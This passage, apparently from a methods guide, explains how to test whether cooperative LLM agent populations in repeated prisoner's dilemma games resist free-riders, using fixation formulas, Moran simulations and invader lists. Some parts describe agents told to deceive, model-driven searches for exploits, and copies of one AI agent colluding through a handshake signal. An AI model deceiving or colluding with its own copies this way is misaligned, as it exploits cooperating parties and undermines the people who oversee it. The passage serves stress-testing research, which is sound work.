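where a is the invader's next move, π(a, s) is its payoff from that move against the move that the program makes in state s, and s′ is the state that follows. V is zero when no rounds remain, so a computer can start there and work backwards. Against Tit-for-Two-Tats, this calculation finds the free-rider that defects every other round, with an extra defection at the end. If even the best invader earns less than the residents earn together, then no single rare invader can succeed under those conditions, and the tester doesn't need a longer list of single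 invaders.

A resident that draws one of 25 programs for each match is harder to exploit, because the invader first has to work out which program it is facing. The tester can find the best invader against each program separately and average the results. No invader that doesn't know the program in advance can beat that average, so a population that passes this test will withstand any such invader.

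This method doesn't work on a language model that chooses its moves live, because its state isn't available in a usable form, and it isn't practical for programs with long memories. In those cases, another model can search for an exploit by trial and error. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* comes close to such a search. Agents running on Kimi K2 rewrote their programs over ten cycles, and each could read its opponent's previous program and the record of play. Some had instructions to deceive when that would help. GPT-4o, acting as judge, found the most attempts at exploitation in these agents' programs, but their gains from exploiting cooperative agents were only moderate.

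This is encouraging but weak evidence for resistance, because the cooperative agents also rewrote their programs in every cycle, so the would-be exploiters had to target programs that kept changing. A stricter test would keep the resident program fixed and let the strongest available model revise its free-rider until the free-rider's payoff stopped rising. Models can probably read the resident's code well enough to do this, since the best ones in the same study predicted with over 85% accuracy whether a program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates.

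A free-rider optimised to invade a population may not last after it takes over. *Emergence and suppression of cooperation by action visibility in transparent games* reports simulations in which players could sometimes see their partner's move before choosing their own. When they saw it often, every strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma was predictable enough to be replaced by one tailored against it, but the replacements could be weak and short-lived. Testers should therefore keep the simulation running after a successful invasion to see whether cooperation returns.

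### Invading in two steps

Some defectors can spread only after agents that look harmless have become common. In a population of Tit-for-Tat players, for example, unconditional cooperators can become common by neutral drift, and a defector can then exploit them. This may take a long time to happen by chance, so it is quicker to replace the residents with unconditional cooperators one at a time and introduce a defector at each step.

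Suppose a population of twelve agents plays ten-round matches. With four unconditional cooperators and seven Tit-for-Tat players, a lone defector totals 29.8 points per round across its eleven matches, less than any other agent. With five unconditional cooperators and six Tit-for-Tat players, it totals 33.4, more than the 30.9 of a Tit-for-Tat player. A test of this population should therefore report that it resists defectors as long as no more than four of the other eleven agents have stopped retaliating.

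For LLM agents, the stepping stone could be any strategy that behaves the same as the resident in a cooperative population but retaliates less. Shortening the resident's prompt, or asking a model to make the resident's strategy more forgiving, would probably produce realistic candidates.

### Why no list is complete

Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, argued that some combination of strategies can invade any strategy that doesn't randomise. Brembs explains the argument with Tit-for-Tat as the resident and two invaders, Tit-for-Two-Tats and suspicious Tit-for-Tat, which opens with a defection. Over ten rounds, the three strategies earn the following averages against the strategies along the top.

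| | Tit-for-Tat | Tit-for-Two-Tats | Suspicious Tit-for-Tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-Tat | 3 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Tit-for-Two-Tats | 3 | 3 | 2.7 |
| Suspicious Tit-for-Tat | 2.5 | 3.2 | 1 |

Neither invader can succeed alone. Against the Tit-for-Tat residents, Tit-for-Two-Tats only ties, and suspicious Tit-for-Tat earns 2.5 while the residents earn 3 with each other. But Tit-for-Two-Tats has an advantage when a few suspicious players are present. It keeps cooperating after their opening defection, so both sides cooperate from then on, whereas Tit-for-Tat falls into alternating retaliation with them. Tit-for-Two-Tats therefore spreads by selection, without needing drift. Once it exceeds five-sevenths of the population, the suspicious players earn more than 3 and spread as well.

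The same method works against other residents, because a strategy also has to specify what to do after moves that its own kind never makes. It uses two invaders. One behaves like the residents until such a move occurs, then responds differently. The other makes that move and rewards the different response. Even always defect is vulnerable, because Suspicious Tit-for-Tat plays the same way as always defect among defectors but earns more when a few Tit-for-Tat players are present (2.5 from them, compared with 1.4 for always defect). According to Brembs, the proof covers every non-random strategy when the chance of another round is high enough (above one-third with these payoffs), and Lorberbaum extended it in 1994 to strategies that randomise.

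Bendor and Swistak replied by distinguishing several kinds of stability, which Kuhn (2025) compares in *Stability Concepts in Evolutionary Games*. For Boyd and Lorberbaum, a resident strategy that ties with an invader must also do at least as well as that invader against every third strategy. No strategy in the repeated game can meet this condition. Bendor and Swistak require only that the resident do at least as well against the invader as the invader does against itself, and strategies with any level of cooperation, from none to complete, can meet this requirement.

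The weaker condition is enough for a resident strategy to survive small invasions, even mixed ones, if strategies grow strictly in proportion to how well they do. In the example, suspicious Tit-for-Tat loses ground among Tit-for-Tat players and dies out, and then Tit-for-Two-Tats no longer has an advantage. The combination threatens Tit-for-Tat only if new suspicious players keep arriving. Even if they held steady at 5% of the population, Tit-for-Two-Tats would gain an edge of only 0.01 points per round, which chance would outweigh for a long time among a dozen agents.

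Bendor and Swistak also showed that conditional cooperators that retaliate need the smallest share of the population to withstand any mixture of invaders, and unconditional defectors need the largest. With the same ten-round payoffs, Tit-for-Tat players need about 6% of the population to earn more than unconditional defectors.

But such a small share is enough only against invaders that also defect on each other. An invader could instead open with a defection, then cooperate with partners that also opened with one and always defect against everyone else. This invader earns 2.8 with its own kind and 1.4 against Tit-for-Tat, and it outearns Tit-for-Tat players once it makes up 46% of the population. Copies of one AI agent could easily use the opening defection as a signal, so a tester who expects free-riders to arrive in groups should include such an invader.

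Occasional mistakes weaken the impossibility result. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* shows that a non-random strategy can then be stable if it is the best response to itself after every possible history. Tit-for-Tat does not meet this condition, because after an accidental defection either player would do better to forgive than to keep retaliating. Tests with mistakes and tests without them therefore each need their own invaders. Willis and colleagues suggest that mistakes may also help free-riders who defect only occasionally, because their defections can pass for accidents.

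### Extortion

In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson described strategies that let one player fix a linear relationship between the two players' payoffs, whatever the other does. An extortionate strategy uses this to take the larger share of any gains from cooperation. With the usual payoffs, one version cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after its partner exploits it, 7/26 after it exploits its partner, and 0 after mutual defection. In a long match, it exceeds the mutual-defection payoff of 1 by three times as much as its partner does. A partner that always cooperates averages 1.91 per round while the extortioner averages 3.73, and the partner can't do better by defecting more.

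This makes extortion effective against a partner that adjusts its behaviour to increase its own payoff, but not in a population where Tit-for-Tat is common. Tit-for-Tat keeps the two players' long-run payoffs equal, which is possible against an extortioner only if both average 1, so the match ends in mutual defection. Extortioners also average 1 with each other. García and van Veelen cite work by Hilbe and colleagues in which extortion helped cooperation get started but was never a stable outcome. Yandell's news report *A Twist in Evolutionary Game Theory* describes another study in which a selfish strategy of this kind failed over time in an evolving population.

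The exceptions depend on how agents change strategy. In *Defection and extortion as unexpected catalysts of unconditional cooperation in structured populations*, Szolnoki and Perc (2014) placed players on networks with five strategies to choose from. Extortion always died out when players imitated their neighbours. When players could switch to any strategy that would give them a higher payoff at that moment, whether or not a neighbour used it, all five strategies coexisted if the temptation to defect was large enough or some players had many more connections than others. Operators are closer to the imitating players when they copy successful agents, and closer to the other players when they try out new prompts.

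An extortioner poses no special threat to fixed programs and usually invades them poorly. It matters more when the residents are live models or when operators tune their prompts to raise payoffs. In either case, the residents could come to cooperate unconditionally, which would leave them open to ordinary defectors. This is a guess, but a two-step test could check it by introducing an extortioner first and ordinary defectors second.

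### A minimum set and the claim it supports

A good starting point is to test every strategy in a small class. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* (2025) recommends that the strategies in a model be unbiased and computationally equivalent. The usual trio of always cooperate, always defect and Tit-for-Tat seems to fall short of this, since only Tit-for-Tat uses memory and the set leaves out Suspicious Tit-for-Tat, which opens by defecting. There are 32 non-random strategies that remember one round, because each consists of an opening move and a response to each of four possible outcomes. Martinez-Vaquero, Cuesta and Sánchez (2012) went further in *Generosity Pays in the Presence of Direct Reciprocity*. For strategies that remember one round, including random ones, they traced all possible invasions of each stable population they knew of, then the invasions of the populations that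 resulted.

For LLM agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a defensible minimum would be:

- all 32 one-round-memory strategies, singly and in pairs (496 pairs);
- strategies that start defecting at each possible round, if agents know or can guess the length of the match;
- every selfish strategy from the residents' own model, entered separately, after checking that it exploits someone;
- the same from at least one other model, preferably a stronger one;
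- the best response to the resident, calculated where possible and otherwise found by a model that can read the resident's code or query it freely;
- all of these again after replacing some of the residents with unconditional cooperators.

The list should also include a defector that leaves its partners if agents can choose whom they interact with, and an invader that recognises its own kind if many copies of one agent may arrive together. Except for the selfish strategies and the model-driven search, everything on the list is a short program that takes almost no compute to run.

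Anyone claiming stability should report the resident, its model and prompt, the invaders and their initial share, the match length, the error rate and the payoff of the most successful invader. Zúñiga Bolívar does part of this by limiting the conclusions to the one library of strategies generated for each model and prompt. For Qwen3-Max, the published payoffs support the limited claim that, in error-free matches of 1,000 rounds, cooperative strategies written under the Default prompt earn 3.00 with each other, and a rare invader using the same model's aggressive strategies earns 1.00 against them.

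## Calculating from payoffs whether a free-rider can invade

A tournament between cooperators and free-riders produces four average payoffs, which are often enough to work out whether free-riders would spread. The calculation takes very little work, so a tester should do it before running any simulation.

| | Against a cooperator | Against a free-rider |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperator earns | a | b |
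| A free-rider earns | c | d |

### The invasion margin and the threshold

A single free-rider in a large population of cooperators meets almost only cooperators. It earns c per round while they earn a, so its share of the population shrinks if the invasion margin, a − c, is positive. The corresponding margin for a population of free-riders, d − b, measures how well it resists a lone cooperator.

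As free-riders become more common, all four payoffs start to matter. If a share x of the population cooperates and agents meet at random, a cooperator earns ax + b(1 − x) on average and a free-rider earns cx + d(1 − x). The cooperator's lead is

(a − b − c + d)x − (d − b),

which is zero when

x* = (d − b) / (a − b − c + d).

The denominator is the sum of the two margins. When both margins are positive, cooperators earn more if their share is above x* and free-riders earn more if it is below. Free-riders therefore earn more when their own share is above 1 − x*, which is the invasion threshold.

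The replicator equation turns the difference in payoffs into a rate of change. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, give it for two types as

ẋ = x(1 − x)[(a − b − c + d)x + b − d].

It describes a population so large that chance averages out, in which types that earn more than average become more common. The signs of the two margins determine where such a population ends up.

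| a − c | d − b | Result in a very large population |
|---|---|---|
| positive | negative | Cooperators take over from any starting mix |
| positive | positive | Cooperators take over if they start above x*, free-riders if they start below |
| negative | negative | The two types settle into a mixture with a share x* of cooperators |
| negative | positive | Free-riders take over from any starting mix |

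The one-shot prisoner's dilemma belongs in the last row, since a − c is −2 and d − b is 1. If one margin is zero, the other determines the outcome. If both are zero, as they are between Tit-for-Tat and unconditional cooperators, only neutral drift changes the shares.

### A worked example with ChatGPT-4o

Willis and colleagues published payoffs for ChatGPT-4o that fall in the second row. The model is now outdated, but the example is useful because they also ran simulations with the same strategies. With the Default prompt, no noise, and the aggressive strategies counted as free-riders, a was 3.00, b was 1.55, c was 2.09 and d was 1.81.

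The invasion margin is 3.00 − 2.09 = 0.91, and the opposite margin is 1.81 − 1.55 = 0.26. The threshold is

x* = 0.26 / (0.91 + 0.26) = 0.22,

so in a large population the cooperators hold until free-riders make up about 78%.

Cooperators need a larger share of a population of twelve than of a very large one to earn as much as free-riders, because no agent plays against itself. With i cooperators present, each of them meets only i − 1 others, while a free-rider meets all i. In a population of N agents, this raises the share that cooperators need by (a − d) / [N(a − b − c + d)], which here is 0.08. They need 31% instead of 22%, or 3.7 agents out of twelve. Free-riders therefore earn more once there are nine of them, which is 75% of the population, whereas in a very large population they would have to exceed 78%.

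### The Moran process, step by step

A population of twelve can also go the wrong way by luck. A free-rider that earns less than its neighbours may still get copied several times in a row. The Moran process, which Willis and colleagues used for their simulations, includes this kind of luck:

1. Every agent plays a match against every other agent, and its total payoff is its fitness.
2. The computer picks one agent to copy, with probability proportional to fitness.
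3. It picks one agent to remove, with every agent equally likely, and puts the copy in its place.
4. The cycle repeats until only one type is left.

Suppose eleven cooperators and one free-rider play with the ChatGPT-4o payoffs. Per round of play, each cooperator totals 10 × 3.00 + 1.55 = 31.55 across its eleven matches, and the free-rider totals 11 × 2.09 = 22.99. The free-rider is the parent with probability 22.99 / (11 × 31.55 + 22.99), or 6.2%, and its copy replaces a cooperator in eleven cases out of twelve, so the number of free-riders rises to two with probability 5.7%. It falls to zero with a somewhat higher probability, 7.8%, when a cooperator is the parent and the free-rider is removed. Otherwise it stays at one.

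### Deriving the fixation formula

The fixation probability is the chance that the descendants of the invader end up as the whole population. Traulsen and Hauert derive it by comparing neighbouring states of the population. Let φ<sub>i</sub> be the probability that cooperators take over when there are i of them, so φ<sub>0</sub> = 0 and φ<sub>N</sub> = 1. In one cycle the number of cooperators rises by one with probability T<sup>+</sup>, falls by one with probability T<sup>−</sup>, or stays the same. This gives

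φ<sub>i</sub> = T<sup>−</sup>φ<sub>i−1</sub> + (1 − T<sup>−</sup> − T<sup>+</sup>)φ<sub>i</sub> + T<sup>+</sup>φ<sub>i+1</sub>.

Rearranging it gives

φ<sub>i+1</sub> − φ<sub>i</sub> = γ<sub>i</sub>(φ<sub>i</sub> − φ<sub>i−1</sub>), where γ<sub>i</sub> = T<sup>−</sup>/T<sup>+</sup>.

Each additional cooperator thus improves the chance of takeover by γ<sub>i</sub> times as much as the one before. In the Moran process most of the terms in T<sup>−</sup>/T<sup>+</sup> cancel, and γ<sub>i</sub> is simply a free-rider's total payoff divided by a cooperator's total payoff when there are i cooperators. All the improvements together must add up to 1, because they lead from φ<sub>0</sub> = 0 to φ<sub>N</sub> = 1. If P<sub>k</sub> stands for the product γ<sub>1</sub>γ<sub>2</sub>…γ<sub>k</sub>, then

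φ<sub>i</sub> = (1 + P<sub>1</sub> + … + P<sub>i−1</sub>) / (1 + P<sub>1</sub> + … + P<sub>N−1</sub>).

A lone cooperator takes over with probability φ<sub>1</sub>, which is 1 divided by the denominator. A lone free-rider takes over with probability 1 − φ<sub>N−1</sub>, which is P<sub>N−1</sub> divided by the denominator. If everyone earns the same, every γ is 1 and both probabilities equal the neutral benchmark, 1/N.

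These are the values for the ChatGPT-4o payoffs and twelve agents.

| Cooperators | Cooperator's total | Free-rider's total | γ | Running product P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.05 | 20.19 | 1.184 | 1.184 |
| 2 | 18.50 | 20.47 | 1.106 | 1.310 |
| 3 | 19.95 | 20.75 | 1.040 | 1.363 |
| 4 | 21.40 | 21.03 | 0.983 | 1.339 |
| 5 | 22.85 | 21.31 | 0.933 | 1.249 |
| 6 | 24.30 | 21.59 | 0.888 | 1.110 |
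| 7 | 25.75 | 21.87 | 0.849 | 0.942 |
| 8 | 27.20 | 22.15 | 0.814 | 0.768 |
| 9 | 28.65 | 22.43 | 0.783 | 0.601 |
| 10 | 30.10 | 22.71 | 0.754 | 0.453 |
| 11 | 31.55 | 22.99 | 0.729 | 0.330 |

The sum of the running products, plus 1, is 11.65. One cooperator among eleven free-riders therefore takes over with probability 1/11.65 = 0.086, and one free-rider among eleven cooperators with probability 0.330/11.65 = 0.028. The neutral benchmark is 0.083, so a lone free-rider has about a third of the chance it would have by luck alone. A lone cooperator does slightly better than luck, even though it starts out earning less than the free-riders. Cooperators earn less only until there are four of them, and after that their lead keeps growing.

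The formula depends on ratios of payoffs, so adding the same amount to every payoff changes its result but leaves both margins and the threshold x* the same. If the operator paid every agent a flat 10 points per round on top of its winnings, the lone free-rider's fixation probability would rise from 0.028 to 0.069, because the differences between agents would be small compared with their total pay. Other selection rules can also give different numbers for the same table, so a tester who reports a fixation probability should state how payoff translates into copying.

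### Checking the formula against simulations

Willis and colleagues started 100 simulations with four aggressive agents out of twelve and another 100 with eight. Cooperative and neutral agents shared the remaining places equally, and both count as cooperators in the table.

| Free-riders at the start | Neutral benchmark | Formula | Simulations ending all free-riders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3% | 2.8% | not run |
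| 4 | 33% | 18% | 14% |
| 8 | 67% | 58% | 66% |
| 11 | 91.7% | 91.4% | not run |

The formula misses by 4 points in one direction and 8 in the other. With only 100 runs, the standard error is about 4 points for the first figure and 5 for the second, so chance alone could explain both. (The published shares for the start with eight aggressive agents also add up to 102%, so at least one of them must be slightly off.)

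Treating neutral agents as cooperators explains a little of the prediction error. Aggressive strategies earned 2.26 per round against neutral ones and 2.09 against cooperative ones, so neutral agents are easier to exploit. Using the payoffs for neutral agents raises the predictions to about 21% and 61%, which improves the second but makes the first worse.

The formula also uses average payoffs, whereas each simulated agent drew one of 25 strategies for every match, so its payoffs depended partly on luck. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms*, checked how much such randomness matters for hand-written and machine-trained strategies. For the pairs they tested, the formula matched the simulated Moran process perfectly when both strategies were deterministic, but not well when strategies made random choices.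 An agent's chance of being copied is its payoff divided by everyone's total, and calculating that ratio from average payoffs generally does not give its average value.

Larger samples suggest that this is usually a minor problem for LLM-written strategies. Zúñiga Bolívar ran 500 simulations per condition for four newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The formula, applied to those models' Default payoffs, comes within about two percentage points of the simulated result in seven of eight cases. The exception is Gemini 3.1 Pro starting with eight aggressive agents, where the formula gives 42% and the simulations gave 36%.

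Against cooperative agents alone, the formula puts free-riders below the neutral benchmark from every starting mix, though only barely when there are eleven of them. This corrects a conclusion that Willis and colleagues drew from their 66%. Because that result was close to the initial two-thirds share, they inferred that aggressive agents had neither an advantage nor a disadvantage at that point, and expected them to have an advantage if cooperators started out any rarer. But 66% in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate from about 57% to 75%, which includes the formula's 58%.

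When 10% of moves flipped at random, ChatGPT-4o's aggressive strategies earned less than its cooperative ones against both types, so the replicator equation predicts that cooperators win from any starting mix. But when eight of the twelve agents start as free-riders, the finite-population formula gives the free-riders a 52% chance of winning, and they won 59% of the simulations. Selection is weak when the two types earn similar payoffs, and in a small population a starting majority can matter more than the difference in payoffs.

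### Stability in a finite population

The usual definition of evolutionary stability assumes a very large population, and Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues (2004), in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, proposed a version for N agents. Applied to resident cooperators, it requires that

1. c(N − 1) < b + a(N − 2), and
2. d(N − 2) + c(2N − 1) < b(N + 1) + a(2N − 4).

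Under the first condition, a single free-rider earns less than the cooperators around it. Under the second, the free-rider's fixation probability is lower than 1/N if payoffs only slightly influence who gets copied. Swapping a with d and b with c gives the same test with free-riders as the residents.

ChatGPT-4o's cooperators easily meet both conditions in a population of twelve, with 22.99 < 31.55 and 66.17 < 80.15. Its free-riders meet the first, with 17.05 < 20.19, but fail the second, since 65.65 > 63.37. Willis and colleagues correctly called these aggressive strategies evolutionarily stable against the model's cooperative ones in the usual sense. The strategies are not stable by the finite-population definition, because selection slightly favours a lone cooperator replacing them. When payoffs have little influence, this holds in populations of seven or more.

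The difference is much larger for Tit-for-Tat. A lone Tit-for-Tat player cannot spread in a large population of unconditional defectors. Among eleven defectors, in ten-round matches, the fixation formula gives it a 0.157 probability of taking over, nearly twice the neutral benchmark. It needs to be copied by chance only once, because two Tit-for-Tat players among ten defectors already earn more than the defectors do. Nowak and colleagues found that such takeovers are most likely in populations of intermediate size. In very small populations, helping a partner means helping a large part of the competition. In very large ones, the newcomer is rarely copied by chance often enough to start earning more than the defectors.

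A claim of stability therefore needs to specify the population size. Nowak and colleagues give a payoff table for which only the first of two types is stable with up to 12 agents, both are stable with 13 to 52, and only the second is stable with 53 or more. In *Evolutionary game dynamics in finite populations*, Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues count eight possible patterns of selection between two types in a finite population, compared with three in an infinite one.

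A strategy can resist invasion well without cooperating widely. Knight and colleagues estimated fixation probabilities for all pairs of 164 strategies in populations of 2 to 14. The strategies that resisted invasion best used a handshake. One that emerged from training opens by cooperating twice and defecting once, then cooperates with partners that opened the same way. Residents lose very little to the handshake when they meet each other, so a stays close to 3, while the handshake lowers c for nearly every other strategy. The invasion margin becomes large because residents withhold cooperation from strategies that don't open the same way, including ones that would have cooperated. The best invaders were mostly strategies that never defect first but retaliate.

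### The one-third rule

Theorists write fitness as 1 − w + w × payoff, where w, the intensity of selection, is how strongly payoffs influence copying. At w = 0 copying is random, and at w = 1 fitness equals payoff, as in the simulations by Willis and colleagues. Nowak and colleagues showed that in a large population, when w is small and each type is the best response to itself, selection favours a single cooperator replacing free-riders if x* is below one-third.

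In a large population, the rule is equivalent to the condition a + 2b > c + 2d. Traulsen and Hauert explain it by noting that, over the course of an invasion, an invader meets its own type in about a third of its interactions and residents in the other two-thirds. For ChatGPT-4o, the cooperators' side is 6.10 and the free-riders' side is 5.71, in line with x* = 0.22. For free-riders invading cooperators, the threshold is 1 − 0.22 = 0.78, which is too high because the rule requires it to be below one-third.

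The rule doesn't depend much on the copying process. According to *Universality of weak selection* (2010), it holds for the Moran process, models with separate generations and a large class of other processes, although some birth-death processes violate it. The strength of selection matters far more. Traulsen and Hauert specify that N × w must be much less than 1, but with twelve agents and w = 1, N × w is 12. The exact formula happens to agree with the rule for twelve agents, but not for 100. A lone ChatGPT-4o cooperator among 99 free-riders has a fixation probability of about 0.006, below the neutral 0.01, although x* is unchanged.

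*The limits of weak selection and large population size* (2016) points out that the comparison with 1/N can depend on whether one first makes selection weak or the population large. *Evolutionary Multiplayer Games* (2014) notes that when selection is strong, the finite-population criterion reduces to the ordinary condition for evolutionary stability. A computer can evaluate the exact formula almost instantly, so a tester with a payoff table has little reason to rely on the rule. The rule is more useful for judging published results that report only a threshold.

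### When four payoffs are not enough

Pairwise calculations can miss an invasion that needs a third type. In a population of twelve agents playing ten-round matches, a lone defector among Tit-for-Tat players has a fixation probability of only 0.003. If those were the only two types and mutants appeared very rarely, defectors would make up the whole population about 2% of the time. Adding unconditional cooperators as a third type raises that to about 29%, because a lone unconditional cooperator replaces the Tit-for-Tat players by drift with probability 1/12, and a lone defector can then replace the unconditional cooperators with probability 0.47.

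This calculation uses a method that *Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation* (2025) describes for any number of strategies. The method treats each uniform population as a state and uses the pairwise fixation probabilities to find how often the population moves between states. In this calculation, a population with ChatGPT-4o's three dispositions is all aggressive 18% of the time, all cooperative 43% of the time and all neutral 39% of the time.

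The method requires each invasion to finish before the next one starts. If three types are present, a type's chance of taking over the population can depend on the mix of the other two. *Evolutionary game dynamics with three strategies in finite populations* (Wang, Fu and colleagues) therefore distinguishes a type that selection favours whatever that mix is from a type that it favours only for some mixes. The paper solves a system of linear equations for the fixation probabilities instead of using the two-type formula. This is still a small computation with a dozen agents and a handful of types.

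In a game where four players share a common fund, each type's payoff depends on whether none, one, two or three of the other players contribute, so there are eight payoffs instead of the four in a two-player game. The difference between the two types' average payoffs may not change linearly as cooperators become more common, so there can be more than one threshold. Free-riders might fail when rare, succeed when they make up 30% of the population and fail again at 60%. The fixation formula still works for two types because it uses only each type's payoff at every possible mix, but the tester has to measure or calculate the payoffs for each mix separately. The same problem arises in two-player games if agents choose their partners or react to what the rest of the population is doing.

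**Agents that change.** The table describes fixed strategies. If a model rewrites the prompts in each generation, or a free-rider revises its program after a failed invasion, the payoffs have to be measured again. A table may not even apply to the same game with different payoffs. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, had five models play a ten-round game at ten payoff scales. Multiplying all payoffs by the same factor leaves the incentives unchanged, and therefore x* and the fixation formula too, but it shifted cooperation rates by as much as 0.636, in opposite directions for different models. The largest effects came at the original scale and below it. Programs already written would not react to scaling unless they used the payoffs as input, but a model asked to write new ones might. A tester should measure the table with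 the payoffs that the agents will face.

A small error in the payoffs matters most when a result is close to its benchmark. If ChatGPT-4o's cooperators earned 1.50 against free-riders instead of 1.55, a lone cooperator's fixation probability would drop from 0.086 to 0.078, below the neutral benchmark of 0.083, and selection would oppose the cooperator instead of favouring it. A lone neutral agent is already below that benchmark, at 0.074. In contrast, a small error would not overturn the finding that cooperators resist the average free-rider. The free-riders' payoff against cooperators would have to rise from 2.09 to about 2.7 before selection favoured a lone free-rider, and an average over a library of 25 strategies is unlikely to be off by that much.

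## Running the test over generations

The fixation formula works when agents use a few fixed strategies with known payoffs. If agents rewrite their prompts or react to what the rest of the population is doing, a tester has to run the generations and observe the results.

### The procedure

1. Fix the resident library. Save the model version, prompts, strategies and code, and change nothing afterwards.
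2. Run the residents undisturbed for as many generations as the test will last, and record how much they cooperate.
3. Replace one resident, picked at random, with one free-rider.
4. Have the agents play, and total each agent's payoff.
5. Choose which agents to copy and which to remove, using a rule set in advance.
6. Fill the empty places with copies, or with rewritten versions if the test includes mutation.
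7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 until the free-rider's descendants take over, die out or reach a generation limit set in advance.
8. Repeat the run with new random seeds, and then with newly written libraries.
9. Run the reverse test, with one cooperator in a population of free-riders.

The undisturbed run shows whether cooperation collapses on its own. Without it, a tester could mistake such a collapse for an invasion. It also helps to introduce the free-rider at several points in that run, because neutral drift may have replaced some of the retaliating residents by the later points.

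In step 4, payoffs should depend on an agent's strategy, not its place in the schedule. In the Donor Game, an agent that receives in the last round ends up richer than one that gives. Vallinder and Hughes therefore ran the game twice per generation, so that every agent received in the last round of one game, and selected agents by their average payoff across both.

The limit in step 7 is needed because some free-riders neither take over nor die out. Suppose a free-rider defects in a tenth of its rounds against tolerant cooperators and in every round against other free-riders. It earns 3.2 per round against a cooperator but only 1 against another free-rider. Cooperators earn 2.7 against it and 3 with each other. A single free-rider among eleven cooperators totals 35.2 per round, while each cooperator totals 32.7, so the free-rider tends to spread. Once there are three free-riders in the group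 of twelve, each earns less than a cooperator. In a very large population, such free-riders would settle at about 11%. A tester who recorded only takeovers would call this population resistant.

Running the simulation with a new random seed changes which agents get copied and which strategies meet, but testing different strategies requires having the model write a new library of them. Zúñiga Bolívar ran 500 simulations per condition, all drawing on the same 25 strategies for each disposition. These simulations give a good measure of how much results vary by chance in selection, but they can't show whether the model would write similar strategies next time.

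The reverse test matters because free-riders will probably arrive more than once. If single free-riders and single cooperators appear rarely and equally often, the ratio of their fixation probabilities determines how much of the time the population is all free-riders or all cooperators. With the ChatGPT-4o payoffs and the Moran process, the probabilities are 2.8% for a free-rider and 8.6% for a cooperator, so a population of twelve agents would be all cooperators about 75% of the time. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) applies the same reasoning to agents that enforce a norm. Enforcement is stable in its model without chance, but under persistent mutation the long-run share of enforcers vanishes, even if mutations are equally likely in both directions.

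Studies differ in how many agents can change in one "generation". The Moran process replaces one agent at a time, Vallinder and Hughes replaced six of twelve, and in Willis, Zhao and colleagues' simulation of 512 users, every agent could switch in every generation. Reporting the number of replacements per agent makes studies easier to compare.

### Keeping the top half or copying a better-paid peer

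Vallinder and Hughes kept the richer half of each generation and discarded the rest. This rule uses only the ranking, so an agent just below the cut is discarded along with one that earned nothing. With exact copying and the average ChatGPT-4o payoffs, a lone free-rider among cooperators dies out in the first generation, but so does a lone cooperator among free-riders. If free-riders always outearned everyone else, their number would double each generation, on average, and a single one could take over a population of twelve in four generations.

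Imitation is more gradual. An agent compares its payoff with that of a random peer and copies the peer with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β × payoff gap)),

where the gap is the peer's payoff minus its own and β is the strength of selection. At β = 0 the agent copies half the time whatever the payoffs, and when β is very large it copies any peer that earns more. Willis, Zhao and colleagues set β to 1 and scaled payoffs to run from 0 to 1. A peer that earns 0.1 more then gets copied with probability 0.525, and one that earns 0.1 less with probability 0.475. Even the largest possible gap only raises the probability to 0.731.

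The table shows these rules applied to the same ChatGPT-4o payoffs and twelve agents. For imitation, I means that one agent revises at a time, with payoffs divided by 5 so that they run from 0 to 1.

| Rule | Lone free-rider takes over | Lone cooperator takes over | Time all-cooperative if both arrive rarely and equally often |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 8.3% | 8.3% | 50% |
| I, β = 0.25 | 7.4% | 8.5% | 53% |
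| I, β = 1 | 5.1% | 8.8% | 63% |
| Moran process | 2.8% | 8.6% | 75% |
| I, β = 4 | 1.0% | 8.9% | 90% |
| I, β = 10 | 0.03% | 6.5% | 99.6% |
| Top half survives | 0% | 0% | Depends on the start |

Cooperators resist the free-rider under every rule, but at β = 0.25 the effect is so small that a tester would need thousands of runs to detect it. In the reverse test, selection slightly favours a lone cooperator up to β = 4 but works against it at β = 10, because strong selection usually removes it before there are other cooperators.

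Testers should report the rule's formula, the value of β and the scale of the payoffs, because the rule's name is not enough to identify it. For example, *Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation* (2025) uses the imitation formula but calls the procedure a Moran process.

Rounding the number of agents can affect the result as much as the formula that sets it. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran prisoner's dilemma tournaments with 24 agents. Some were LLMs that chose every move, and the rest were classic programs. After each phase, they multiplied the number of agents of each type by the square of the ratio of its score to the average, then rounded to whole agents. With two agents per type, a type has to score 12% above average to gain an agent and more than 13% below average to lose one. In one tournament, no type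 gained or lost an agent in five phases. Payne and Alloui-Cros describe this as a stable equilibrium, but types with noticeably different payoffs would have produced the same result.

### Selection strength, population size and repeated arrivals

Stronger selection helps whichever type earns more. It protects cooperators in the ChatGPT-4o example. But in Willis, Zhao and colleagues' common-fund game with groups of four, raising β from 0.25 to 4 cut the share of Collective agents from 53% to 18%. *Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation* reports that in a population where anyone can meet anyone, costless messages sustain cooperation only when selection is weak.

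Multiplying all payoffs by ten has the same effect as multiplying β by ten under the imitation rule, but has no effect on the Moran process. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* shows how to check whether a result depends on such choices. Its theoretical model covers 80 combinations of population size, β and error rate. In all of them, Always Defect became more common as payoffs grew, and its share exceeded 90% at large payoff scales. A model of fixed strategies takes little enough computation to run this many times.

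Luck matters less in larger populations. At β = 1, a lone ChatGPT-4o free-rider among eleven cooperators is about 60% as likely to take over the population as it would be without selection. Among 99 cooperators, with the same payoffs and β, that figure is about 0.2%.

In group games, the size of the population relative to the group also matters. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) studies a game in which six players contribute to avert a shared loss, and compares populations of 6 and 30. With six agents, the whole population plays in one group and shares the same outcome, so an agent that contributes less than the others never finishes behind them. With thirty agents, a free-rider can bring the loss on its own group and earn less than agents in other groups.

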